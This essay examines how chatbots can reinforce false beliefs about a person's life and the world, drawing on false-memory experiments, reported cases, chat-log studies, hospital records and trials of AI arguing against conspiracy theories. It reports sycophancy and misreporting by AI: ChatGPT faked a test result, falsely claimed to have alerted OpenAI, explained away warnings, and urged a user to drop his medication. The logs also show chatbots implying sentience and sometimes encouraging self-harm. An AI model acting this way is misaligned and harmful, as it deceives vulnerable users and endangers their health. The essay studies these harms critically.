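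Companies might also make their models less agreeable. Osler doubts that they will want to, and Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports that OpenAI promised a "warmer and friendlier" GPT-5 after users complained in August 2025 that it was less flattering. Her deeper objection is that a model can't check what someone's mother is like. That is true, but a model doesn't need to verify Dana's past to point out that she has mentioned only the relationships that ended.

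### When a story begins as play

When Chail told a companion app that he was a Sith assassin, he could simply have been playing a game. Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that most conversations with chatbots are a kind of make-believe. He holds that a chatbot's text has no literal meaning, because nothing intends to communicate through it. Users treat the text as a prop, as children treat a carpet as lava, and imagine that a character is speaking.

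Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and concluded that the program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play. If she had really believed the program was a person, she would have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and might have worried about switching it off at night.

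Believing differs from imagining in how a thought connects with the rest of a person's mind. A person can rationally imagine something while believing the opposite. But a belief has to be responsive to evidence, and it guides what the person does after the pretence ends. By this standard, Chail was no longer pretending when he set off for Windsor. Mallory accepts that some users really are deluded, but does not explain how a person goes from imagining something to believing it.

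His account may explain how claims move from make-believe to real belief. People often use make-believe to learn about the real world. For example, one can remember where the town of Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot and looking at the arch of the foot. Similarly, someone who reports that "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" takes a claim from make-believe and relies on it in the real world.

Suppose Dana asks the chatbot, for fun, to write her life as a novel. In the first chapter, the heroine's friend abandons her without a word. Dana knows that this is fiction and that no person wrote it, but she is curious what it might reveal about her. By the fifth chapter, she is telling her sister that she has finally understood what that friend did to her. Her mistake was to believe a claim about her own past because it appeared in the novel, not to think the chatbot was a person. Picturing Italy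 as a boot can reliably help someone find Crotone because Italy really has that shape, whereas the novel only had to fit what Dana had typed and make a good chapter.

Much of such a story can be invented. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) examines 366 short first-person "memories" of its author's life that OpenAI models had drafted for a gift book. The models had a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her records. A check against her memoirs, talks and other writing confirmed the scene in only 12 entries. Another 19 contradicted the record, for example by saying she had children. The largest group, 227 entries, placed invented scenes among real people, employers or settings.

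An unconfirmed scene may be true, because most moments in a life leave no trace and the language model that did the checking could be wrong. But even when Renze gave newer models excerpts from her records, 83.3% of the scenes they wrote failed the check. She could recognize inventions that clearly contradicted her life, but a plausible scene set in a real office would be harder to reject ten years later.

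### Chatbots and false memories

People partly reconstruct the past when they remember it, so a conversation about it can change what they remember. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of a robbery. Most of them then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers had left their car, although they had come on foot.

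Some participants answered questions in a written survey, and others answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script. A third group talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. If someone said there had been a camera, this chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. A control group skipped the questioning.

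| How participants were questioned | False details remembered right away | False details remembered a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the harm seems to have come from the agreement and elaboration rather than the chat format. The agreeable chatbot group's rate of false memories was 3.4 times the control group's at first and 1.8 times a week later. The gap narrowed because the control group's errors increased. The agreeable chatbot group was also about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group, while confidence in true memories was similar in all groups.

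In a later experiment, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read a news article and assigned some of them to discuss it with a chatbot that mixed false points with true ones. This group had more false memories than people who had read a misleading summary. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, notes that the researchers tested recall immediately, on material of no personal importance.

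People can acquire false memories of their own lives too, although Dana remembers her own friend far better than these participants remembered a stranger's robbery. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* reviews a study by Hyman and colleagues in which interviewers asked 51 students about real childhood events and an invented one, such as spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. Nobody recalled the invented event in the first interview, but 25.4% did by the third. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight such studies, in which about 30% of people formed a false memory. The figure rose to 46% when the suggestion included information about the person and an exercise in imagining the event, but no photograph of it.

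A chatbot can easily supply personal details, since most of the memories that ChatGPT saves come from what users have typed, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). It can now also supply pictures. In an MIT Media Lab experiment, people viewed images and later saw either the same images again or AI-generated videos made from altered versions. Those who saw the videos had about twice as many false recollections. A chatbot could therefore plausibly change Dana's memory of her friend, but no one has yet tested this with ordinary conversations about people's own lives.

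The way a chatbot asks questions can affect whether people's sense of understanding an event reflects how much they remember. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second video of an apparent robbery and write a witness statement with GPT-4. For about half of them, the model followed a protocol for interviewing witnesses, so it would ask what color a car was but not whether it was red. Both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a memory test. With the protocol, people who felt that they understood the event clearly also tended to remember more of it (a correlation of 0.55). With ordinary GPT-4, people who felt this way tended instead to trust the model's output more (0.66). The groups were small and there was no comparison group without AI, but the result fits Nguyen's warning that people can feel that something is clear without understanding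 it.

Careful questioning can also help. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, witnesses who first gave an account to a chatbot modeled on police guidance remembered more in a later interview than witnesses who gave no early account. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* found that children recalled a staged event more accurately after a language model supplied opening questions meant to put them at ease. For Dana, "What happened with that friend?" is a safer question than "When did she start to pull away?", which assumes that the friend pulled away.

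### Benefits of a rewritten story

Many people use AI to interpret their lives more kindly, and this can make them feel better. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account using cognitive reframing, a therapy technique for finding a more balanced way to see an event. "I'm a complete failure for missing that deadline" might become "It was a setback, but it's an opportunity to learn."

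Most participants felt less negative emotion after reading the new version. They also found it less authentic and less their own, although it was often closer to the person they wanted to be. Some regarded the AI as a mirror that validated them, some as another self, which could motivate or alienate them, and some as an outsider giving advice. The study had no comparison group and lasted one session, so it can't show whether the rewriting caused the relief or whether the relief lasted. Yang and colleagues also cite research in which AI reframings reduced negative emotions more than human reframings did.

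The participants' discomfort may have been useful, because a person who notices that a sentence doesn't sound like them has a reason to reject it. Osler worries about the opposite case, in which people let a chatbot's interpretation of their lives override their own because it seems objective. She calls this narrative deference, a term she borrows from the philosopher Eleanor Byrne. But she also fears that users have too much control, since they can lead a chatbot to confirm whatever story they prefer by choosing what to disclose. Dana did a little of both, supplying only the episodes that fitted the pattern and then accepting it from the chatbot.

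Osler also describes a benefit that depends on records more than on conversation. Someone who is depressed may be unable to believe that the depression will pass. A mood tracker that shows earlier episodes lifting after a few weeks can help them hold on to a more accurate story, because those entries date from before the present episode and aren't changed by their current mood.

### Whether a coherent and helpful story is enough

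A defender of Dana's conversations might accept all this and still say that a story about one's own life needs only to be coherent and help the person live, not to be as factual as a police report. Different people draw different lessons from the same divorce, and it would be odd to insist that only one lesson is correct.

This is persuasive for meanings and values. The isolation objection concerns beliefs about facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Whether a lost friendship was the great sorrow of Dana's youth or a minor one depends partly on what she cares about, and no document could settle it. If two interpretations fit the facts equally well, she may reasonably choose the one that helps her. Coherence with her other values is also a good reason to accept an interpretation, since she has little else to go on.

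The argument fails for past events. "She discarded me" is partly a claim about what another person did, and being helpful does not make it true. It may also be unfair to the friend, who is not part of the conversation. Feeling better also does not show that the story is accurate, for the same reason that recovery did not prove Freud's interpretations. *Revisiting delusions to demystify human agency* (2024) discusses a similar objection to therapy with psychedelic drugs, that it gives patients comforting delusions.

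Predictions fall in between. Suppose that friends would stay with Dana 80% of the time if she trusted them, but only 20% of the time if she expected to lose them. Each outlook would be accurate once she held it, so she could not use the evidence to choose between them in advance, but she would have an excellent reason to choose trust. This works only if her attitude has that much influence, which is a fact about the world. Believing that she can't be laid off, for example, won't protect her job.

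Dana can therefore revise much of her story without waiting for proof. She could decide that the lost friendship taught her to value the friends she has. That would be an interpretation she chose, not a delusion or a fact she discovered. But if she wants to know whether her friend discarded her, she will have to look at their old messages or write to the friend.

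## What case reports, chat logs and hospital records show

Dana is hypothetical, and her worry is ordinary. The real conversations that reporters and researchers have studied most closely are more extreme, because people usually shared them only after something had gone badly wrong. Two of these cases show in detail how a chatbot replied when its user began to doubt.

### Allan Brooks and the number pi

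In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi in simple terms. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, follows the next three weeks through a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Brooks remarked that current ways of modeling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Brooks and the chatbot soon had a theory in which numbers can "emerge" over time, and ChatGPT proposed using it to crack encryption and build a levitation machine.

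Brooks hadn't finished high school, and he had doubts from the start. Eight hours after his first question, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. According to Futurism, he told the chatbot to "be honest". He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

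Brooks also wanted proof. ChatGPT wrote real programs to attack standard encryption, and when they made little progress, it reported success anyway. It had made up what looked like a test result confirming the theory, and Brooks didn't know enough to notice. The reporters consulted the mathematician Terence Tao, who found nothing persuasive in the formulas or the programs.

If the encryption had really failed, the world was in danger, so Brooks began to warn people. ChatGPT drafted messages to security professionals and government agencies. The only person who responded, a mathematician at an American federal agency, asked for proof. ChatGPT wrote that the others were silent because the findings were so serious, and later that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". The silence was evidence against the discovery, but ChatGPT's explanations gave Brooks a reason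 to take it as confirmation.

A rough calculation shows how much it should have counted. Suppose a recipient ignores such a message 95% of the time if the discovery is worthless and 80% of the time if it is real. One unanswered message then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84, and means very little. But if twenty people independently fail to answer, the ratio is

$$0.84^{20} \approx 0.03$$

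and the odds that the discovery is real fall to about a thirtieth of what they were.

Brooks's contact with other people during these weeks didn't help. When he sent his best friend a screenshot, the friend wrote back, "You might be onto something!" But the friend's opinion depended on what Brooks had shown him of the conversation. ChatGPT also told Brooks several times that it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI, so he may have thought that someone there could step in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the transcript, found that these claims were false (Nolan 2025, in the Chinese edition of Fortune).

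According to Michigan Public (2026), Brooks began to doubt his discovery when the experts did not respond. He asked ChatGPT whether it could all be a hallucination, and it replied, "The work is sound." He then described the discovery to Gemini, the Google chatbot he used at work, which put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Brooks took this answer back to ChatGPT, which after a long exchange replied that none of it was real.

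When Brooks consulted Gemini, it helped that the model had no earlier replies to build on, since he presented the whole fantastic scenario in one message. The reporters later gave excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and had each write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. It also helped Gemini that a model's training covers encryption well, unlike the intentions of Dana's manager.

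### Eugene Torres and the simulation

The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions. In May 2025, after a difficult breakup, he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. ChatGPT asked whether he had ever had moments when reality seemed to glitch. He replied "not really", but said he felt that something about the world was wrong. ChatGPT then built on that feeling and ignored the "not really". It soon called him one of the "Breakers", souls whose task was to wake false systems from within.

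Torres spent the next week trying to escape the simulation and talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day. On its advice, he stopped taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, took more ketamine, and cut off friends and family, the people most likely to contradict the story. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain such a break with reality.

About five days into the conversation, Torres wrote that a message advising him to get mental help had appeared and then vanished. ChatGPT replied that this was "the Pattern's hand — panicked, clumsy and desperate". As happens with self-sealing beliefs, the reply turned a warning that might have ended the conversation into a sign that the false world was fighting back.

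Torres began to doubt the chatbot over a much smaller matter. He needed $20 to renew his ChatGPT subscription, and it suggested reciting a script to a co-worker and pawning his smartwatch. Neither idea worked. That failure was easy to see, whereas claims about a hidden simulation are hard to test.

Torres demanded the truth, and ChatGPT replied, "You were supposed to break." It wrote that it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and that it was now undergoing a "moral reformation". Torres believed this second false story too. It explained everything that had happened under the first, including the lies, and gave him a new mission to expose them. When the article appeared in June 2025, he thought he was corresponding with a sentient AI and had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality. Brooks had taken his doubts to a different chatbot, whereas Torres took his to the one that had misled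 him.

Dana's theory included no date on which anything had to happen, but a chatbot's story sometimes includes a prediction that can be checked. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT told Micky Small, a writer in California, that she would meet her soulmate on April 27, just before sunset, at a nature preserve by the sea. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that she went and nobody came.

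### When a false belief is a delusion

Two professionals disagreed about whether Brooks had been ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She pointed to his lack of food and sleep and his grandiose ideas, and thought his cannabis use was significant. The therapist Brooks began seeing in July told the reporters he didn't think Brooks was psychotic or clinically delusional.

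The standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", so a belief can be wildly wrong without being a delusion. Brooks's belief fits this definition poorly, because he questioned it repeatedly and gave it up within about three weeks. Dana's belief fits even less well. Managers do push people out, and she would probably change her mind if someone showed her the agendas.

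*An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that most reported cases of "AI psychosis" involve delusions without the other symptoms of psychosis (hallucinations, disorganized thought and speech, or trouble functioning). Some researchers therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

There is no sharp line between delusions and ordinary odd beliefs, and many healthy people hold ideas that resemble delusions. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion*, whether such an idea is a clinical matter depends mostly on how much it preoccupies the person, how firmly they believe it and how much distress it causes. A chatbot could therefore make a harmless belief serious, even if it didn't suggest the belief, by keeping the person preoccupied with it and making them more certain of it.

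A delusion also need not form part of a coherent system. The Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler described patients who believed they were kings or popes but did humble chores around the hospital without complaint. Similarly, Torres kept going to work and asked ChatGPT to help with his office tasks while he believed that the world was false. A coherentist would want his beliefs about the simulation to have some bearing on how he approached that work.

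### The chat logs of 19 users

Two well-reported cases can't show what is typical. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from 19 people, the same group that *The Dynamics of Delusion* studied. Some volunteered through a survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

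After reading samples, the team wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot implying that it is sentient or a user expressing a delusion. The team then used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. A match required a score of at least 7, or at least 9 for some codes, including those about harm.

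The researchers checked this against human judgment on 560 messages, each rated by three people. The model's judgments matched the majority of raters 77.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the raters themselves.

| What the message contained | Average share of messages | Human majority agreed with the model's matches in the check |
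|---|---|---|
| The chatbot praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| The chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| The chatbot restated what the user had written | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| The chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| The chatbot implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| The user expressed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The model tended to report too many matches. Among the 280 randomly chosen messages in the check, it found a match in 49, while the majority of human reviewers found a match in 25 of them. The figures for grand significance and restatement are especially doubtful, but those for praise and claims of sentience are much more reliable.

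Moore and colleagues write that markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, though their chart's caption gives more than 70%. Neither figure shows that the chatbots agreed falsely that often, because the markers include restating and encouraging, which a sympathetic listener also does. The study had no ordinary conversations for comparison, so it can't show that chatbots praise people more in delusional conversations than in others.

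The code for delusions has a similar limitation. It applies to messages that express genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible, and excludes fiction and widespread beliefs such as astrology. It is based on what people wrote, so it doesn't measure how firmly they believed it or whether they were ill.

Evidence against the story came up less often. The model marked 6,145 chatbot messages, about 3% of the total, as explaining such evidence away. In one example, a chatbot told a user that a failed first run did not mean the idea was wrong, because they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". Another user, who believed that an AI was sentient, shared articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this material and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

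These examples are clear, but the count is not reliable. Of the 20 messages the researchers checked for this code, none met the model's final cutoff, and the human majority saw no dismissal in any of them. The check therefore produced no confirmed case by which to judge the other 6,145. The study also doesn't report how often the chatbots took contrary evidence seriously, so it can't show how they usually responded to it.

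The logs also contain a lot of affection. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations went on more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. This may be because affection keeps people talking, or because people who talk for hours become affectionate. A user who loves a chatbot has more to lose by doubting it than Dana does.

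One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in just over half of these cases, and encouraged self-harm or made it easier in about a tenth.

Most of the models in these logs are now old, but the newer models tested in *DelusionEval* (2026) still showed behaviors typical of delusional spirals. The study used 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had been through such spirals. Like the reporters' experiment with Brooks's transcript, it tested how a model responds when a conversation has already gone wrong, which a single-question test would miss.

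### Case reports and hospital records

Chat logs rarely come with a medical history, but clinicians can record what else was happening in a patient's life. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues published a case report about a 26-year-old woman with first-time psychosis. According to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), her delusions centered on "digitally resurrecting" a dead sibling through a chatbot. Before they began, she had been short of sleep for 36 hours and had restarted a stimulant. Either can contribute to psychosis, so we can't tell from this case what the chatbot added.

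The same summary describes a 41-year-old man with AI-themed delusions of persecution and grandeur. He had used AI heavily at work, but he had also slept very little, taken anabolic or hormone supplements, and had an earlier drug-induced psychosis.

Hospital records cover many more people in much less detail. In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen and colleagues searched psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients whose use of a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. That figure includes possible harms of any kind, not only delusions.

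The largest study so far, by Zachary Bergson and colleagues, appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the researchers searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, about one in 7,700, whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of generative AI.

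Of the patients who had used chatbots, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of the others. Some of these patients may already have been ill when they turned to a chatbot. A first episode can begin before anyone recognizes it, and a person in its early stages may use a chatbot to make sense of what is happening. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, described such patients as "hungry for answers". The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the chatbot cases, was the object of the delusion in another 21%, and only rarely set off new symptoms.

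The researchers had to infer the chatbot's role from records, using a rating system that nobody has clinically validated. They also note that 24 of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and link this to the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for that link because chatbot use was growing quickly and about 57% of the study period fell after the release, so even a steady rate would have put about 16 cases there.

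### Reports from users and their families

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts of harm that the Human Line Project collected through its website. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Not every respondent was asked about validation, so it may also have happened in some of the other 52. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious.

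Second-hand accounts mentioned a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognized that something was wrong, more often than first-hand accounts did, by 38 percentage points. This may be because someone in the middle of a delusion can't report having lost insight, or because families write mainly about the worst cases.

In 44.9% of the survey accounts, the writer or the person's family suspected a new mental illness, while only 11.4% described an existing one getting worse. The Vanderbilt researchers, by contrast, saw chatbots mostly as amplifiers. Both can be right, since a family may miss early symptoms that a clinician later finds in the history. The survey accounts are also unverified, and their writers had already decided that a chatbot was to blame.

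Morrin et al. and Moore et al. both found many of the people they studied through the Human Line Project. Their results agree on several points, including the prominence of beliefs about conscious AI. But the results are not fully independent, because anything unusual about the group's members could affect both.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions

The technology writer John Gruber (2025) objected to the Torres article the day it appeared. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them. Kashmir Hill, who wrote the article, later took a much stronger position in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, where she and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI adjusted a product used by hundreds of millions of people and inadvertently destabilized some of their minds.

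Historical cases give some support to Gruber. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and radio and television later appeared in delusions too. New technology often supplies the content of a delusion without causing it. At Vanderbilt, 28 patients had AI-themed delusions but no recorded use of generative AI, which suggests that this also happens with AI.

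Unlike a radio, a chatbot answers its user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* inferred from the order of messages in its chat logs that people and chatbots influenced each other. People's delusional messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbots, while the chatbots' effect on people was weaker at first but lasted longer.

The order of messages doesn't prove causation, though. Something absent from the logs, such as a sleepless night, could make a person's messages more delusional over several hours, while the chatbot's replies merely showed the change first. An experiment could settle the question, but inducing delusions in people would be unethical.

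Lost sleep is also hard to classify as a cause or a symptom. Brooks skipped meals and slept less because he was absorbed in the conversation, and he used more cannabis as the stress grew. Each of these could have made him more vulnerable to the next exciting message. If so, the chatbot contributed to risk factors that a doctor might list as alternative explanations.

I think chatbots have probably made some people's delusions worse. The transcripts show chatbots supplying new beliefs and explaining away warnings, and the Vanderbilt ratings also support this conclusion. There is much less evidence that chatbots often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

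### How many people are affected

In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to roughly 560,000 people. The estimate does not show what caused those signs. Any group that large includes many people who would be ill even if they had never used a chatbot, and some of them will write to one about their symptoms.

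The Vanderbilt figure of one in 7,700 patients has the opposite weakness, since a case appears in the records only if a clinician learned about the chatbot use and wrote it down. If clinicians recorded only one case in five, the true number would be about 140 rather than 28, still fewer than one patient in a thousand. The records also omit people who never sought care. The figure covers psychiatric patients at one medical center, so it doesn't measure the risk for chatbot users in general.

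### How well the trap fits these cases

Brooks and Torres largely meet the four conditions for a coherentist trap, though not equally well.

| Condition | Brooks | Torres |
|---|---|---|
| The beliefs come to support one another more | Yes. The formula broke encryption, which created a danger, which explained the experts' silence | Partly. The simulation explained the vanished warning, but he carried on with his job |
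| The new support comes from the two parties' replies | Mostly. His friends' enthusiasm also depended on what he showed them | Mostly, though the breakup and the ketamine may have made the story more convincing |
| Confidence rises with the mutual support | Yes, with repeated doubts | Yes, within about a week |
| They do not look for contrary evidence, or they reinterpret it | He looked for it, and ChatGPT explained it away | ChatGPT explained away the warning, then the lies |

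The larger studies can't test the definition in this way. Moore and colleagues coded messages one at a time, which doesn't show whether a person's beliefs came to fit together better or whether the person became surer of them. The Vanderbilt categories describe what a chatbot did to symptoms, so a patient with a single delusion unconnected to their other beliefs could be among the 28 without being in a coherentist trap. Hospital records also wouldn't include someone like Dana, who is in a trap but isn't ill.

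Brooks's case also shows that looking for outside evidence may not be enough. Unlike Dana, he wrote to people who could have told him he was wrong, but when they didn't answer, he asked ChatGPT what their silence meant.

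## Whether outside evidence changes entrenched beliefs

Allan Brooks began to give up belief in his discovery after a second chatbot put the chance that it was real close to zero. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether a chatbot can also weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. If those beliefs were as resistant to evidence as many psychologists thought, a few minutes of counterevidence should hardly change them.

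### Arguing with 2,190 believers

The first large test was *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, summarized this in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The model then received the participant's reasons and instructions to argue against the theory. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the participant rated the same sentence again. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic, such as firefighters.

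The researchers ran two such experiments with a total of 2,190 believers. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, a reduction of about 20%. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Most people therefore still leaned toward their theory afterwards, but less firmly.

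When the researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, average belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. Even if the 14% who didn't respond had all gone back to their original belief, the effect would still be 12.7 points.

The effect was smaller for people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview (5.8 points). Participants' belief in other theories they had accepted beforehand, which the conversation hadn't covered, also fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group. That would make sense if conspiracy beliefs support one another, though participants may have become more careful about evidence in general.

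A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. But a model instructed to argue against whatever it is given might also talk people out of believing in conspiracies that really happened. Only 1.2% of participants named one of these, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control program. Their belief did not fall on average, and the difference from the false theories was statistically significant. With so few people, the estimate for the true conspiracies ranges from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52.

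### Which part of the conversation does the work

A conversation like this offers facts, but also politeness, attention and an apparently neutral partner. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time to find out which of these matter. In their first experiment, they assigned 1,290 believers to eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
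|---|---|
| Nothing (the original method) | 10.9 |
| They told the model to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| They asked the model for very short replies, which halved their length | 13.8 |
| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| They told participants that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| They left the participant's evidence out of the sentence to be rated | 13.3 |
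| They took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| They told the model to persuade without evidence or counterarguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the original. In it, the model still wrote that the theory was false but relied on stories and appeals to empathy. An earlier draft of *Just the Facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported a null effect for this version. The newer analysis finds a small drop in belief, but some of it may not be due to persuasion, because belief also fell by 1.4 points in a later control group that discussed unrelated topics. The other comparisons could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half the whole effect, so tone and framing may still matter somewhat.

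Participants were right to give little weight to disagreement alone. A model instructed to argue against every theory will do so whether or not the theory is true, so its disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the facts it presents can count as evidence.

The second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether reducing belief requires a conversation. The full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message answering the participant's stated reasons lowered it by 11.8. After adjusting for the control group, the single message had about 79% of the full dialogue's effect.

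Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a person also seems to matter little. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Confidence in conspiracy beliefs fell in every version, with no significant differences between versions. Confidence also fell for poorly supported beliefs that involved no conspiracy. Cheng and colleagues had similarly found that flattering advice was equally convincing whether people attributed it to an AI or a person.

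*Just the Facts* combined three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds a little more, but the effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was well below average. The effect wasn't limited to socially isolated believers either. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group. An echo chamber in Nguyen's sense should have protected these people's beliefs, unless they had learned from it to distrust journalists and scientists but not chatbots.

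These effects are large for persuasion research but modest as responses to evidence. In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9. If the ratings are probabilities, someone whose belief changed by exactly that much went from odds of about 4.1 to 1 down to 1.9 to 1, as though the whole conversation had a likelihood ratio of about 0.47. The remark from Dana's colleague, with a ratio of 4, should have moved her further. For a theory as badly supported as a faked moon landing, an update of 0.47 is far too small.

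### Antisemitic theories and breaking news

Some conspiracy theories are bound up with prejudice, which might make them harder to correct. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Some of them argued with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a control group, about as much as for other conspiracy theories. A third group read only that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Arguing with Claude lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this label did, so the label alone lowered belief by about 4 points compared with the control group.

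The participants' reasons varied widely. Of the claims they made in support of the "Great Replacement", a theory about a plot to replace white Christians, 60% came from only one person each. A model can respond to the particular claims each person makes, including those that a leaflet written in advance would miss.

About a month later, roughly half of the immediate effect remained. Average belief among people who had argued with Claude had risen only from 67.4 to 70.3, still short of its original level, but belief in the control group had fallen. The conversation also reduced belief less among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic theories overall.

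All these theories had been around for years, so a language model could draw on a large record of investigations and rebuttals. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested what happens when that record barely exists. Within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, they surveyed 789 people, 472 of whom held a conspiratorial view of the event. Arguing with Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered belief by 7.0 points (0.38 standard deviations) more than an unrelated chat did. In September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, they repeated the experiment with 1,042 believers and a newer Gemini model, and found an effect of 7.5 points (0.37 standard deviations).

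Other participants read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, which did little to lower their belief. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list after the attempt on Trump and by 6.5 points more after Kirk's death. True facts are therefore not enough if they don't address the person's own reasons. This agrees with the result for single messages, which worked without any further conversation, perhaps because they were tailored.

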